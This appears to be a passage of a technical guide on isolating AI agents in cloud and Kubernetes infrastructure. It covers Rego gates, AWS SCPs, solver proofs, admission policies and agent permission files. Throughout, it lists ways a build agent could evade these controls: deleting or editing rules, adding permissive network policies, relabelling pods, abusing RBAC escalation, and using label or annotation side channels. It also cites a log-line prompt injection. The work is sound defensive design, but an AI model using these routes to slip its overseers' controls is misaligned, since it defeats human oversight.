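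A company can have its pipeline reject this automatically. Policy-as-code means writing such restrictions as programs that a tool evaluates. Open Policy Agent is an open-source tool for this, with its own language, Rego. HashiCorp's Sentinel does a similar job. The pipeline saves the Terraform plan, converts it to a structured text format, evaluates the rules against it, and applies the plan only if no rule objects. *ARPaCCino* (2025) gives a small working example, a Rego rule that rejects any virtual machine without exactly four processor cores. A rule for the audit agent can have the same form:

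```rego
package terraform

import rego.v1

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.planned_values.root_module.resources
  r.type == "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule"
  r.values.security_group_id == "sg-audit"
  net.cidr_intersects(r.values.cidr_ipv4, "10.0.1.0/24")
  msg := "The build subnet may not connect to the audit agent"
}
```

The rule goes through the resources that would exist after the change. It selects incoming firewall rules in the audit agent's security group (a real identifier would replace `sg-audit`) and tests whether their permitted addresses overlap with the build agent's. If they do, it adds a message to the list of objections, and the pipeline stops. The test also catches broader firewall rules, such as one that admits the whole internet.

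This rule works for the plan that the build agent proposed, but it misses much else. It checks only resources outside Terraform modules, which are reusable groups of resources. A firewall rule can also identify permitted senders by their security group, which leaves no addresses to compare. If the plan creates the audit agent's security group in the same step, the group's identifier doesn't exist yet, so this rule's third condition can't match and it doesn't flag the plan.

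Deletions are a bigger gap because the rule checks the planned values, which describe what will exist afterwards, and a deleted resource doesn't appear in them. A plan to destroy everything, like the one at DataTalks.Club, would pass. Rules against deletion have to check the plan's list of changes.

A stricter rule would list the few connections the audit agent may have and reject any plan that adds another or changes the agent's network in any way. It would block some harmless maintenance, but the rule's author would not have to foresee every way of writing a firewall rule.

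### How often agents' code fails such checks

Several studies have measured how often models write infrastructure code that breaks security rules. The rates are high, but they depend heavily on the rules and on whether the model was told about them.

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write Terraform for 17 AWS tasks and ran the scanners Checkov and Trivy on the valid results. When the prompt didn't mention security, Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy in 4 of 134 cases and Checkov in none. When the prompt named the specific checks, it passed Trivy in 92.5% of cases and Checkov in 23.1%. It was the best of the seven, while GPT-5.4 passed Trivy in only 16.4% of cases with the same prompts.

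In this study, a configuration passed Checkov only if it satisfied every applicable check. The two most common failures were file storage without event notifications and file storage without a copy in a second region, neither of which would let an intruder in. The 23.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the code was dangerous. The third most common failure, missing network traffic logs, does matter for the running example, because people would need those logs to discover that the build agent had been contacting the audit agent directly.

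*Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports flaws that are more worrying for the separation of agents. Sixteen models, given no security guidance, each wrote a web server setup in Ansible, a tool that configures machines. All 16 setups contained security flaws. None used Ansible's feature for encrypting credentials, so sensitive values stayed readable in the files, and six set no file permissions. A password in a shared repository is a control path for every agent that can read the repository. When the prompt included the security requirements, four of the 16 models produced compliant code, and the best did much better than the human-written code in the comparison.

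Barrak and colleagues estimate that, in real repositories, 14.2% of pull requests submitted under a developer's name but containing traces of an agent broadened someone's permissions, compared with 9.8% of human ones. They do not consider the difference established, because a language model assigned the labels and the uncertainty after human checks was large. Among agents' requests that added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened permissions. These figures measure how often a reviewer has to judge a broader permission, not how often agents commit violations, since broadening a permission is often the purpose of the change.

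Reviewers also have more to read, since the median request of this kind changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for a human-written one. Tools can't do all of this review. According to *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), infrastructure files lack runnable test suites, so checking them depends on static scanners, which may give inconsistent results.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested something closer to a policy gate. Each of 186 tasks had Rego rules that encoded what the user wanted, though these were not security rules. GPT-5.4 failed at that gate on 28 tasks. In another experiment, GPT-4o could revise its code up to three times after seeing errors, but still failed the Rego rules on 14 tasks. When the prompt also included the text of the rules, GPT-4o failed them on 3 tasks.

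An agent that can read the policy probably won't propose a connection forbidden by the rule about the audit agent's firewall by mistake. But an agent looking for a gap can study the rule as well. For most companies, letting agents read the policy is probably still worthwhile, provided that the design doesn't depend on secrecy, because mistakes are common and an agent can find many gaps by trial anyway.

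All these measurements concern agents that were trying to do what the user asked, and most of the models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The agents made plenty of unintentional errors for a gate to catch, but the measurements provide little evidence of how well a gate would stop an agent that was trying to bypass it.

### When the agent can merge the rule, or go around it

If the Rego rule is in the same repository as the infrastructure code and the build agent can merge changes there, the agent can make the plan pass by deleting the rule. It can also make the plan pass by editing the pipeline file so that the pipeline no longer runs Open Policy Agent, ignores its result, or loads an older set of rules.

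The agent might not need to merge its edit to a rule for the edit to take effect, because some pipelines test a pull request using the files in that pull request, including the rules. The pipeline then checks the agent's plan against the rule the agent edited and shows the reviewer a green tick. The reviewer can still see the edit, but it may be one line among 302.

The company should therefore keep the rules and the pipeline definition in a separate repository that the agent can read but not change, and have the pipeline fetch a fixed version from there. The safeguard then depends on the people who approve changes to that repository. *ARPaCCino* describes an agent that turns plain-language requests into Rego rules and also repairs infrastructure that breaks them. The separation rules out letting one agent do both jobs unless a person approves the rules, because otherwise the agent could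 change the rules meant to constrain it.

The pipeline holds credentials that can change the infrastructure, so anyone who controls what the pipeline runs can use them. Even computing a plan can execute code from the configuration. A company that plans every pull request automatically should give the planning step read-only credentials and reserve the credentials that can make changes for applying an approved plan.

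These controls cover only changes that go through the pipeline. The agent at DataTalks.Club deleted resources through AWS's command-line tool before it ran `terraform destroy`, and no rule about Terraform plans would have applied to those deletions. If the build agent has its own AWS credentials that let it change the network, it can add the firewall rule directly. The next Terraform plan may not show the new rule, because Terraform only tracks resources in its state file. The agent must therefore have no such rights of its own, and only the pipeline or a separate credential service should be able to make the change.

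### Limits from outside the agent's account

A company can also set a limit at the provider that applies to every tool. AWS customers can group their accounts into an organization and, from its management account, attach service control policies to the other accounts. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these policies set the maximum that any user or role in an account can do, but grant no permissions themselves. A role is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily. The limit applies even to the account's root user and to identities with full administrator permissions in the account.

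In the example, the company could put the audit agent and the relay in one account and the build agent's servers in another. A service control policy on the audit account could then bar everyone except the network team's role from changing firewalls, routes or connections to other networks. Even if the build agent obtained administrator rights in the audit account, AWS would refuse its firewall rule unless the agent could take on the network team's role. To change the policy, the agent would need rights in the management account.

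A permissions boundary is a related limit on a single user or role. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines it as the maximum permissions that an identity-based policy (one attached to the user or role) can grant. AWS says its main purpose is to cap the roles that developers create. The cap matters for an agent that deploys software, because the agent often has to create a role for each new service. Without a cap, it could create a role more powerful than its own and then use it.

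When both limits are present, the permissions that an identity gets from its own policy are an intersection:

allowed actions = identity's policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ service control policies

The build agent's policy might permit it to change any firewall and create any role. If the permissions boundary doesn't allow it to create roles and the service control policy doesn't allow it to change firewalls, the agent can do neither.

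The management account controls service control policies, but a customer-written permissions boundary sits in the same account as the roles it limits. An agent that can edit the boundary, or detach it from a role, can remove its own limit. The company therefore has to deny those actions too, and a service control policy is a good place to do so. Because the boundary limits only identity-based policies, the company also has to check permissions attached directly to resources, such as a storage bucket policy that grants access to a named user.

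AWS documents several exceptions to service control policies, and some of them affect the example.

| Exception | What it means for the two agents |
|---|---|
| The policies don't apply to the management account | A pipeline that runs with this account's credentials has no such limit |
| They don't apply to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act for a customer | If the build agent can direct such a service, the service may do what the agent cannot |
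| They don't apply to users from outside the organization | An outside account that a storage bucket admits keeps its access |
| They can't restrict a short list of tasks and services | Few of these matter here, though the list includes Mechanical Turk, where programs can hire people for small tasks |

The exception for service-linked roles resembles the old problem of a user getting the operating system to read memory for him. How serious it is depends on the service, and many of these roles can do very little.

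The management account can also turn off service control policies altogether. Doing so detaches all of them, and turning them back on does not restore the attachments. No agent that administers infrastructure should have rights in that account. *Managed policies for your organization* describes a limited release in which AWS manages these policies itself, so that the customer's project owners cannot undo AWS's defaults. This would also prevent the customer's agents from changing the policies, but AWS's defaults are not written to keep a company's build agent away from its audit agent.

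Service control policies are also limited because AWS evaluates each request separately, using attributes such as the action, the caller and the resource. They can forbid the build agent to access or change a particular firewall, but they can't express a rule that no path may exist between two machines, because a path usually results from several permitted changes.

### Proving that two agents cannot connect

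Automated reasoning can test that requirement. A program translates the planned network into a logical formula, adds the forbidden connection as an assumption, and passes both to a solver. The solver searches for values that make both true. If none exist, the plan doesn't allow the connection.

For the running example, let *s* be the sender's address and *d* the receiver's. A connection succeeds if all three of these conditions hold:

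route(*s*, *d*) ∧ sender's firewall allows(*s*, *d*) ∧ receiver's firewall allows(*s*, *d*)

The audit agent's firewall currently allows only *s* = 10.0.3.5, the relay. The solver checks whether any *s* in 10.0.1.0/24 can reach *d* = 10.0.2.10. The relay's address is outside that range, so the formula has no solution. The build agent proposes changing the last condition to "*s* = 10.0.3.5 or *s* is in 10.0.1.0/24". If the other two conditions allow the traffic, the solver then finds a solution, such as *s* = 10.0.1.7, which the pipeline can show to a reviewer.

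Testing could not settle this because two addresses and two port numbers (which identify programs on each machine) take up 96 bits, giving about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. A solver can rule out whole ranges at once. Its result also doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the firewall rule, or in which module, as long as the translation covers it. This removes most of the gaps in the Rego rule.

The method is fast enough for a pipeline. *AutoNet* (2024) uses this kind of solver to enforce policies about which parts of a cloud network can reach each other. In its experiments, enforcement took less than 10 seconds for large private networks and less than 250 milliseconds for more realistic requests.

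The check is useful only if it tests the right property. "No packet from the build subnet reaches the audit agent" is easy to check, but the build agent can create servers. If it starts one in a fourth subnet that the audit agent's firewall admits, the statement remains true and the agents can communicate. The property has to cover every machine that the build agent controls or could create. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) deals with translating such requirements from ordinary language into formulas that a solver can check against an AWS template. The paper treats an unsafe translation as unacceptable because it can compromise the safety that the check is supposed to establish.

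Intermediate machines cause a similar problem. The build agent might connect to a maintenance server, and a program there might open a second connection to the audit agent. No single packet travels the whole way, so the formula above doesn't detect this path. To detect it, the company can draw a graph with a node for each machine and a link wherever the solver finds that two machines can connect. It then deletes the relay from the graph and checks whether any chain of links still joins the two agents. The links should have no direction, because a connection carries data both ways once it is open.

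This test would have flagged Artifactory in OpenAI's research environment, since every container connected to it. It would also raise many false alarms in an ordinary company, where nearly every machine connects to the same log collector and package service. A network proof can't determine which of those services could serve as a message board, so a person has to make that judgment.

The cloud's control plane is a shared service of this kind. If the build agent can label a server and the audit agent can list labels, the build agent can send text to the audit agent without any connection between their machines. The network formula leaves out the permissions that determine which labels the audit agent may read.

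The proof also describes a planned state, which lasts only until the next change. An administering agent may make dozens of changes a day, and some may not go through the pipeline that runs the solver, so the company has to repeat the analysis on the live configuration, using an identity that the build agent can't alter. The repeated analysis still misses connections that open and close between two runs, so identity permissions or a limit at the provider have to prevent them.

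## Agents that manage Kubernetes clusters

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. Companies often create the machines with Terraform and use Kubernetes to manage the software on them. An engineer or an agent describes what should run, and Kubernetes starts, moves and restarts containers until the cluster matches the description. Requests go through a single API, which also holds the rules about which containers may exchange traffic. An agent with enough permissions can therefore change those rules with the same kind of request it uses to deploy a web server.

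*KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes a system that turns requests in ordinary language into operations across the whole Kubernetes API, from reading logs to deleting resources and working with permissions. It reports 100% reliability on 200 test queries. A module that relies on a language model does part of the checking of what a user may do. For example, it refuses to create containers for users with read-only access. This is a poor place for the check, because the wording of a request can influence the model's answer. The system also uses Kubernetes' own access control, which doesn't depend on wording.

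### How a change reaches the cluster

A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers that share a network address. Each pod belongs to a namespace, a division of the cluster for one team or purpose, and carries labels, short tags such as `app: relay`. The API server receives requests to read or change these objects and stores the objects in a database, etcd. Programs called controllers watch the stored objects and act on them. To run ten copies of a web server, an agent stores a Deployment object that specifies ten, and controllers create the pods.

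The API server first determines who sent a request. Programs in the cluster usually authenticate as a service account, an identity that belongs to a namespace, by presenting a token.

Role-based access control (RBAC) then determines whether that identity may perform this action on this kind of object in this namespace. A role lists permissions, and a binding gives the role to users or service accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions only add up, and no rule can deny anything. A company can therefore limit the build agent only by never granting it a right, and must check every later binding in case it grants that right.

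Admission control checks the content of a change before the API server stores it. RBAC can let the build agent scale a Deployment, but it doesn't check the number of copies, so it can't allow ten and forbid zero. Admission control can do this, but it doesn't check requests that only read objects.

A company can write admission checks as webhooks or as validating admission policies. A webhook is a program that the API server calls with each matching request. A validating admission policy is a set of rules that the API server evaluates itself. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes these policies as an in-process alternative to webhooks, written in a small language called CEL. Some webhooks can also change the object in the request, for example by filling in a default. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that these webhooks run first and the validating checks run after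 all changes are complete, so the validating checks apply to the version that the API server will store.

The API server is the enforcement point for changes to the cluster. It stores most of its policy in etcd, because roles, bindings and most admission rules are API objects, just as the web servers are.

### The communication policy is a set of objects

Kubernetes lets any pod connect to any other unless someone restricts it. The usual restriction is a NetworkPolicy object. In the running example, suppose the audit agent runs in a namespace called `audit`, the relay in `relay`, and the build agent in `build`. This policy lets only pods in the relay's namespace open connections to the audit agent:

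```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: only-relay
  namespace: audit
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: relay
```

The empty `podSelector` selects every pod in `audit`, and the last lines identify the permitted senders by a label on their namespace. A complete policy would also restrict the audit agent's outgoing connections.

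If *n* policies select a pod for incoming traffic, and policy *i* allows the set of senders *S*ᵢ, the pod accepts connections from

*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₙ when *n* ≥ 1, and from everyone when *n* = 0.

Network policies form a union, unlike AWS's limits on an identity, which intersect. Adding a policy to a pod that already has one can therefore only admit more senders. An agent can open a route to the audit agent by adding a second policy and leaving `only-relay` unchanged, so a reviewer who checks just the original policy will miss the new route.

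The API server stores network policies but does not enforce them. A network plugin, such as Cilium or Calico, runs a program on each machine that reads the policies and blocks forbidden traffic. If a cluster's plugin doesn't support network policies, the API server still accepts them, but they have no effect. The plugin usually runs as pods too, so API objects also describe the enforcement point for traffic between agents.

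### Rights that change the policy without editing a rule

A company that reviews only who may write NetworkPolicy objects will miss most of the ways to change the communication policy.

| Right | Effect on the example | Where a company can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Create a network policy in `audit` | Admits more senders | RBAC, admission control, cluster-wide network rules |
| Create pods or Deployments in `relay` | The new pods count as the relay | RBAC, admission control |
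| Change labels that a rule selects on | Pods or namespaces gain or lose access | RBAC, admission control |
| Start pods on the host network | Their traffic looks like the machine's own | Admission control |
| Change the relay's Service, the fixed name through which others reach it | Messages to the relay go to another pod in its namespace | RBAC, admission control |
| Add a webhook or policy that modifies objects | Changes labels on pods that other people create | RBAC, admission rules loaded from files |
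| Run pods as another service account, or issue tokens for it | The agent acts with that account's rights | RBAC, keeping powerful accounts out of the agent's namespaces |
| Change the network plugin | The rules go unenforced | RBAC, admission control |

Labels need the most care because people treat them as descriptions. If a rule admits every pod labelled `app: relay`, anyone who can put that label on a pod in the right namespace can get that pod admitted. The example avoids part of this problem by selecting all pods in `audit`, so relabelling the audit agent doesn't remove its protection. It also identifies the relay's namespace by a label that Kubernetes sets from the namespace's name and doesn't let anyone change.

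Labels can control admission as well. A webhook can be limited to objects with a certain label, and Red Hat's *Chapter 30. Webhook APIs* warns that users may then skip the webhook by choosing their own labels. Labels can also control permissions. Kubernetes builds its default `edit` role partly from other roles that carry a particular label, so a new role with that label gives its permissions to everyone who has `edit`.

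A pod on the host network uses the network address of the machine it runs on. Most network plugins can't distinguish its traffic from the machine's own, so rules that select pods don't match it. Kubernetes always lets a machine reach the pods it hosts. If the build agent starts such a pod on the audit agent's machine, the network policy probably won't stop it from connecting to the audit agent. Kubernetes' built-in admission check, Pod Security, can forbid these pods, but labels on the namespace normally set how strict it is, and an agent that is allowed to change those labels can relax it.

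Service accounts create longer control paths. An agent that deploys software with the `edit` role can't view or change roles, but the Kubernetes documentation warns that it can read the namespace's secrets and run pods as any service account there. Giving the build agent `edit` in a namespace therefore gives it the rights of every service account in that namespace, including accounts that people add later.

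Because bindings refer to identities by name, someone can also inherit a deleted user's rights by creating a user with the same name, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. The same can happen with service accounts, which the build agent may create routinely. Access to a machine's own management interface through the API server is worse. According to the same document, it lets someone run commands in every pod on that machine and bypasses both audit logging and admission control.

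### What the API server refuses to grant

The API server guards against the most direct escalation. An identity can create a role, change it or bind it to someone only if the identity already holds every permission in that role over the same part of the cluster. A build agent with rights only in `apps` therefore can't create a role that gives it access to the network policies in `audit`.

Kubernetes normally stops an identity from granting permissions it doesn't have, but there are exceptions. An identity with the `escalate` right on roles can add any permission to them. *Getting Into A Bind with Kubernetes* (raesene, 2021) explains that the `bind` right similarly lets someone bind a powerful role, such as cluster administrator, without having its permissions. The third right to look for in an audit is `impersonate`, which lets one identity act as another. An agent that installs other companies'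 software often has to create roles for it, and the easiest way to make the installation work is to give the agent `escalate` or full administrator rights, either of which disables the check for the identity that most needs it.

The guard also acts only when someone writes a role or a binding. When the build agent starts a pod that runs as a more powerful service account, it writes neither, so the server doesn't compare the agent's permissions with the account's.

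Wildcards weaken access control over time, because a role that uses `*` to cover every kind of object also covers kinds added later. If the company adds a new kind of network policy to protect the audit agent, an agent with such a role can write policies of that kind from the first day.

### Network rules for the whole cluster

Ordinary network policies can't prevent someone from allowing more traffic by adding another policy. Cluster-wide policies can, because they can deny traffic. Cilium and Calico have their own versions, and the Kubernetes networking group is developing a common format. In that format, the network plugin applies the administrator's rules first, in order of priority. A rule can allow a connection, deny it, or leave the decision to the policies in the namespace.

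In the example, the company would write one rule that passes connections from the relay to the namespace's own policies, and then a second that denies all other connections to `audit`. If the build agent later adds a network policy to `audit` that admits its own pods, the plugin denies their connections before it reaches that policy.

These policies don't belong to any namespace, so an agent whose rights come from roles in individual namespaces can't write them. But they are still objects in the same API, and a cluster administrator can delete them. They also select pods and namespaces by label and depend on the same plugin.

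### Podala Narasimha's architecture

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) combines many of these controls for agents that operate clusters. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, perhaps through a line in a log the agent read, and requires every control to hold anyway.

The agent's pods can reach only the cluster's name service, the language model and a gateway, so they have no route to the API server. They also hold no credentials for it. To change anything, the agent sends a tool request to the gateway. The gateway checks the agent's identity, and a policy engine evaluates the tool together with its arguments, because the same tool can scale a service to three copies or to zero. If both checks pass, the gateway forwards the request to a tool server, which holds the credentials and calls the API server.

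The gateway waits for a person to approve disruptive actions in production. Each approval covers one exact combination of tool and arguments and then expires, which resembles the single-use grant that Wu and colleagues proposed. The agent can also open a pull request, and another program applies the change once a person merges it.

The architecture uses two agents with a restricted channel between them. A reader agent examines logs and other untrusted text but cannot change anything. A planner agent decides what to do but receives only the reader's summary, marked as quoted material. This resembles the pairing of the build agent and the audit agent. To stop one agent from impersonating another, Podala Narasimha relies mainly on the gateway, with support from the network.

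A validating admission policy in the API server backs up the gateway. The best argument for having both is that the agent could get hold of a token and call the API server directly. That request would bypass the gateway, but the API server evaluates its admission rules on every change it accepts, whoever sends it.

The sample rule is much narrower than this purpose. It stops agents from deleting Deployments and StatefulSets, scaling them to zero, or changing them in the agents' own namespace or in Kubernetes' system namespaces. It doesn't cover network policies, so if RBAC allowed it, an agent with a stolen token could open a route to another agent without triggering the rule. The gateway's namespace isn't one of the protected namespaces either, although replacing the gateway would defeat most of the design.

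The rule also applies only to service accounts in the agents' namespace. The tool server normally sends the request under its own account from a different namespace, so the rule doesn't cover it. This weakens the defense against one of the paper's four worked attacks, in which the agent reads a log line containing an instruction to scale a payment system's checkout service to zero. Podala Narasimha counts the sample rule as a backstop in case the gateway is misconfigured, but as written it would let the tool server's request through. The samples are meant as illustrations, and elsewhere the paper calls for admission rules that match both agents and tools, so the error is easy to fix. But it is hard to notice, because the rule looks right and lets the request through without an error message.

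The advice on permissions is more complete. Agents get roles in individual namespaces and no write access across the cluster. They can't run commands in other pods, read secrets, issue tokens or change roles. These restrictions should also cover the service accounts that workloads run under, because an identity that can edit a Deployment can make it use any service account in the namespace. The company's platform team owns the bindings between service accounts and cloud permissions, so that an agent can't gain cloud rights by editing its own account's settings.

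Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how often attacks succeed against the architecture or how much the controls slow an agent down. The evaluation consists of the four worked attacks and a table matching threats to controls, and the paper proposes experiments for future work. The design makes sense because it relies on what the agent can reach, not on the model's intent. It is unknown how well the design works on a real cluster, where teams add exceptions for years.

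### A rule for the audit agent

A short admission policy can protect the network policies in the running example:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-audit-network
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["networking.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE", "DELETE"]
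      resources: ["networkpolicies"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !(request.namespace in ['audit', 'relay']) ||
      'network-team' in request.userInfo.groups
    message: "Only the network team may change these policies"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-audit-network-binding
spec:
  policyName: protect-audit-network
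  validationActions: ["Deny"]
```

The second object activates the first. Suppose the build agent has gained the right to write network policies everywhere, and it submits one that lets pods in `build` connect to `audit`. RBAC permits the request. The API server evaluates the expression. The namespace is `audit`, so the first half is false. The agent's service account isn't in the group `network-team`, so the second half is false too, and the server rejects the request. The same request for the namespace `apps` would succeed.

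The rule lists who may make the change and refuses everyone else. A rule that refused the build agent by name would fail as soon as the agent acted through a tool server or another service account. Podala Narasimha's sample has this flaw. The allowlist still depends on RBAC to restrict impersonation, because an identity allowed to impersonate a member of the network team can pass the check.

Several rights in the table remain open. For example, the build agent could start a pod in `relay`, and the network policy would treat it as the relay. A rule about who may create pods there is not enough, because when the agent creates a Deployment, a Kubernetes controller creates the pods under its own identity. The company has to check Deployments and every other kind of object that causes pods to be created, or deny the build agent all write access to that namespace in RBAC and keep it denied.

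The Kubernetes API, like the server labels in a cloud account, is a channel that no network rule covers. Anyone who can write a Deployment can attach free text to it as an annotation, and Podala Narasimha lists annotations among the places where an attacker can leave instructions for an agent. The company can narrow this channel by having a tool server remove annotations before the audit agent receives the object.

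### Admission policies can't protect themselves

`protect-audit-network` is an API object, so an agent with the right to delete admission policies can delete it. Adding another admission policy to forbid the deletion doesn't help because, according to Kubernetes (2026), the API server never applies such policies or webhooks to the objects that configure admission control. If it did, a faulty rule could block every attempt to repair it and lock administrators out.

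The exemption covers six kinds of object: validating and modifying policies, the bindings for each, and the configurations of validating and modifying webhooks. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* describes which checks still apply to these objects.

| Mechanism | Checks changes to network policies | Checks changes to admission rules |
|---|---|---|
| RBAC | yes | yes |
| Admission policies and webhooks created through the API | yes | no |
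| Admission policies and webhooks loaded from files | yes | yes |

Until recently, RBAC was Kubernetes' only built-in protection for a company's admission rules, and RBAC can't deny anything to an identity with full administrator rights. The file-based option was introduced in version 1.36 as an experimental feature, off by default. Kubernetes (2026) announced in August that version 1.37 promotes it to beta, and its feature list shows the option on by default from that version. However, it has no effect on a cluster until the operators supply the files.

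The operators put the rules in a directory on the machine that runs the API server and specify its location in the server's start-up configuration. The server loads the rules before it accepts any requests. Nobody can see or change them through the API. When someone edits a file, the server switches to the new version if it is valid and otherwise keeps the old one. If a file is invalid at start-up, the server doesn't start. An administrator can always repair a bad rule by editing the file, so these rules can safely apply to the six exempt kinds.

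To load the audit agent's rule this way, the company adds `.static.k8s.io` to the end of the policy's name and the binding's name, and also where the binding refers to the policy. Kubernetes reserves that ending for rules loaded from files. Such rules can't refer to other objects in the cluster, because they have to work before the database is available, but the audit agent's rule doesn't need to refer to any.

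Loading rules from files also puts them in force from start-up. Rules that exist only in the API take effect after someone creates them, so a cluster that is new or being restored from a backup runs for a while without them. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the check to cover initialization and recovery for this reason. An agent that builds and restores clusters works while those rules are missing.

The documentation includes a sample rule that prevents anyone from changing or deleting admission rules with a "protected" label, but it doesn't prevent anyone from creating new rules. An agent with permission to create them could add a modifying policy that puts the relay's label on its own pods or anyone else's, so a company should restrict creation as well.

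Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the design document for the feature, considers other solutions. Adding deny rules to RBAC would have required a major redesign and wouldn't have closed the start-up gap. Companies can also use external tools that put deleted rules back, but the rules are missing until the tool restores them. An agent can send a message within a few seconds, and restoring the rule afterwards doesn't retrieve the message. According to the document, a drawback of using files is that people can no longer list all the active rules through the API. In the example, the audit agent would need read access to the files or to the repository they come from to check the rules.

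The developers present the feature as a guarantee that cluster administrators can't remove a company's basic security rules. That is true of requests through the API, but the rule files must also be stored where the agent can't write to them. The post suggests that operators can distribute the rules with ordinary configuration tools, or even through a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object that holds settings. If the build agent can edit that ConfigMap, it can edit the rules and so remove the protection.

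The disk is also a concern in clusters that companies run themselves, where the API server is often on a machine that belongs to the cluster. An identity with full administrator rights may be able to start a pod there that can write to the machine's files. A file-based rule can forbid such pods, but it has to cover all of them. The documentation's sample rule against privileged containers exempts the system namespace `kube-system`, so an agent that can create pods in that namespace can use them to avoid the rule.

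### Where to put the agent and the policy

Podala Narasimha allows the agent to run either in the cluster it operates or in a separate management cluster that administers others. Using one cluster is cheapest, but it puts the objects that restrict the agent, including its network policy, its gateway and most of its admission rules, in the same API the agent is deployed to change. This can work if the agent's rights stay within a few namespaces, but not if it has full administrator rights.

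A management cluster helps only if the right parts are in it.

| Arrangement | What an agent with full rights in the workload cluster can still change |
|---|---|
| Agent and policy in the same cluster | Everything in the API, including network policies and admission rules |
| Original policies in a management cluster, which copies them to the workload cluster | The copies, until the next correction |
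| The workload cluster's API server in a management cluster, with admission rules in files | Objects that the file-based rules don't protect, and possibly the machines and the network plugin |
| API server in the cloud provider's control plane | Everything in the API that the provider doesn't protect |

Copying policies from a management cluster protects the originals, but the network plugin reads the copies. If an agent deletes a copy, it can make the blocked connection until a program in the management cluster restores the rule. This arrangement works well against mistakes and gives people a record of every difference between the two clusters, but it offers less protection against an agent that needs to send only one message.

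Some companies run the API servers of their workload clusters as pods in the management cluster. The database, start-up settings and rule files are then on machines that the workload cluster's pods don't share, and full administrator rights in the workload cluster don't extend to those machines. This is the strongest of the four arrangements for a company that needs to give an agent those rights, because a file-based rule can protect both the network policies and the other admission rules.

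The agent shouldn't run in the management cluster unless its rights there are very narrow. That cluster holds credentials for all the clusters it administers, and an agent that can start pods beside the programs that use those credentials could gain control of every one of those clusters in a few steps.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell managed Kubernetes services in which they run the API server, so neither the customer nor its agents can reach the server's disk. Customers generally can't set the start-up options that load rules from files, so they can't load rules this way until the provider offers the feature. They have to guard rights in their cloud account as well as those in Kubernetes. On Amazon's service, for example, an identity with the necessary permissions in the AWS account can make itself a cluster administrator without any prior rights in Kubernetes. The service control policies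 and permissions boundaries that limit an agent in AWS are therefore part of the cluster's access control.

A simpler way to keep two agents apart is to put the audit agent and the relay in their own cluster, in a separate cloud account where the build agent has no identity. The build agent can then have wide rights in its own cluster, because the agents are separated by a cloud firewall rule that the API of the build agent's cluster can't change. The company has to pay for another cluster and let the relay accept connections from outside. That is probably cheaper than keeping every role, label and service account in a shared cluster correct for years. Separate clusters also avoid relying on a network plugin that the build agent could disable if it gained root access on the machines.

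## Agents that edit orchestration and permission files

Kubernetes keeps its rules behind an API, which can check each change before storing it. Many agent systems keep theirs in plain text files, where anyone who can write to the file can change the rules. Coding agents routinely edit text files, and the rule files are often in the same folder as the code.

### Five kinds of file that work as policy

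| File | What it controls | A change that would connect the build agent and the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Container orchestration file, such as a Docker Compose file | Which containers run, and which networks and storage they share | Put both agents on one network or give them a shared folder |
| Topology file of an agent framework | Which agents exist and which may message which | Add a direct link |
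| List of tool servers | Which outside programs an agent can call | Give both agents a tool that stores text |
| Build workflow file | What the build system runs, and with which credentials | Have a build job deploy a relay that keeps no log |
| Permission settings | What an agent may do without asking | Let the build agent run network commands without approval |

Tool servers are programs that give an agent extra functions, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If two agents can save notes on the same tool server, they have a message board like the one on Artifactory.

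Anthropic documents two files inside the project folder that can hold Claude Code's permission settings. Colleagues receive `.claude/settings.json` once someone commits it to version control, so a reviewer can see changes to it. The other file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, stays on one machine. Claude Code tells the version control system to ignore it, so changes to it never appear in a pull request.

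The local file also gets more trust. According to Anthropic, rules that permit actions take effect only after a workspace-trust step if they are in the shared file. Such rules in the local file skip that step unless the repository supplied the file. This is sensible protection against a malicious repository, but it probably protects less against the agent, which runs under the user's account and could write a local file that looks like the user's own.

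MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* records a command injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. The security company Wiz, in its own *CVE-2025-53773* page, traces the flaw to the assistant's ability to change a project settings file without approval. According to HEAL Security, the August 2025 fix requires the user's approval for changes to security-relevant configuration.

### A topology file with two jobs

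Suppose the company in the running example uses an agent framework with this topology file:

```yaml
agents:
  build: {image: "build-agent:3.2", copies: 2}
  audit: {image: "audit-agent:1.8", copies: 1}
  relay: {image: "relay:2.0", copies: 1}
messages:
  - {from: build, to: relay}
  - {from: relay, to: audit}
  - {from: audit, to: relay}
  - {from: relay, to: build}
```

The build agent has good reasons to edit this file. It raises the number of copies when the workload grows, and changes the image (the packaged software that a container runs) when a new version of an agent is ready. The framework's runtime, the program that starts the agents and delivers their messages, automatically reloads the file after each edit.

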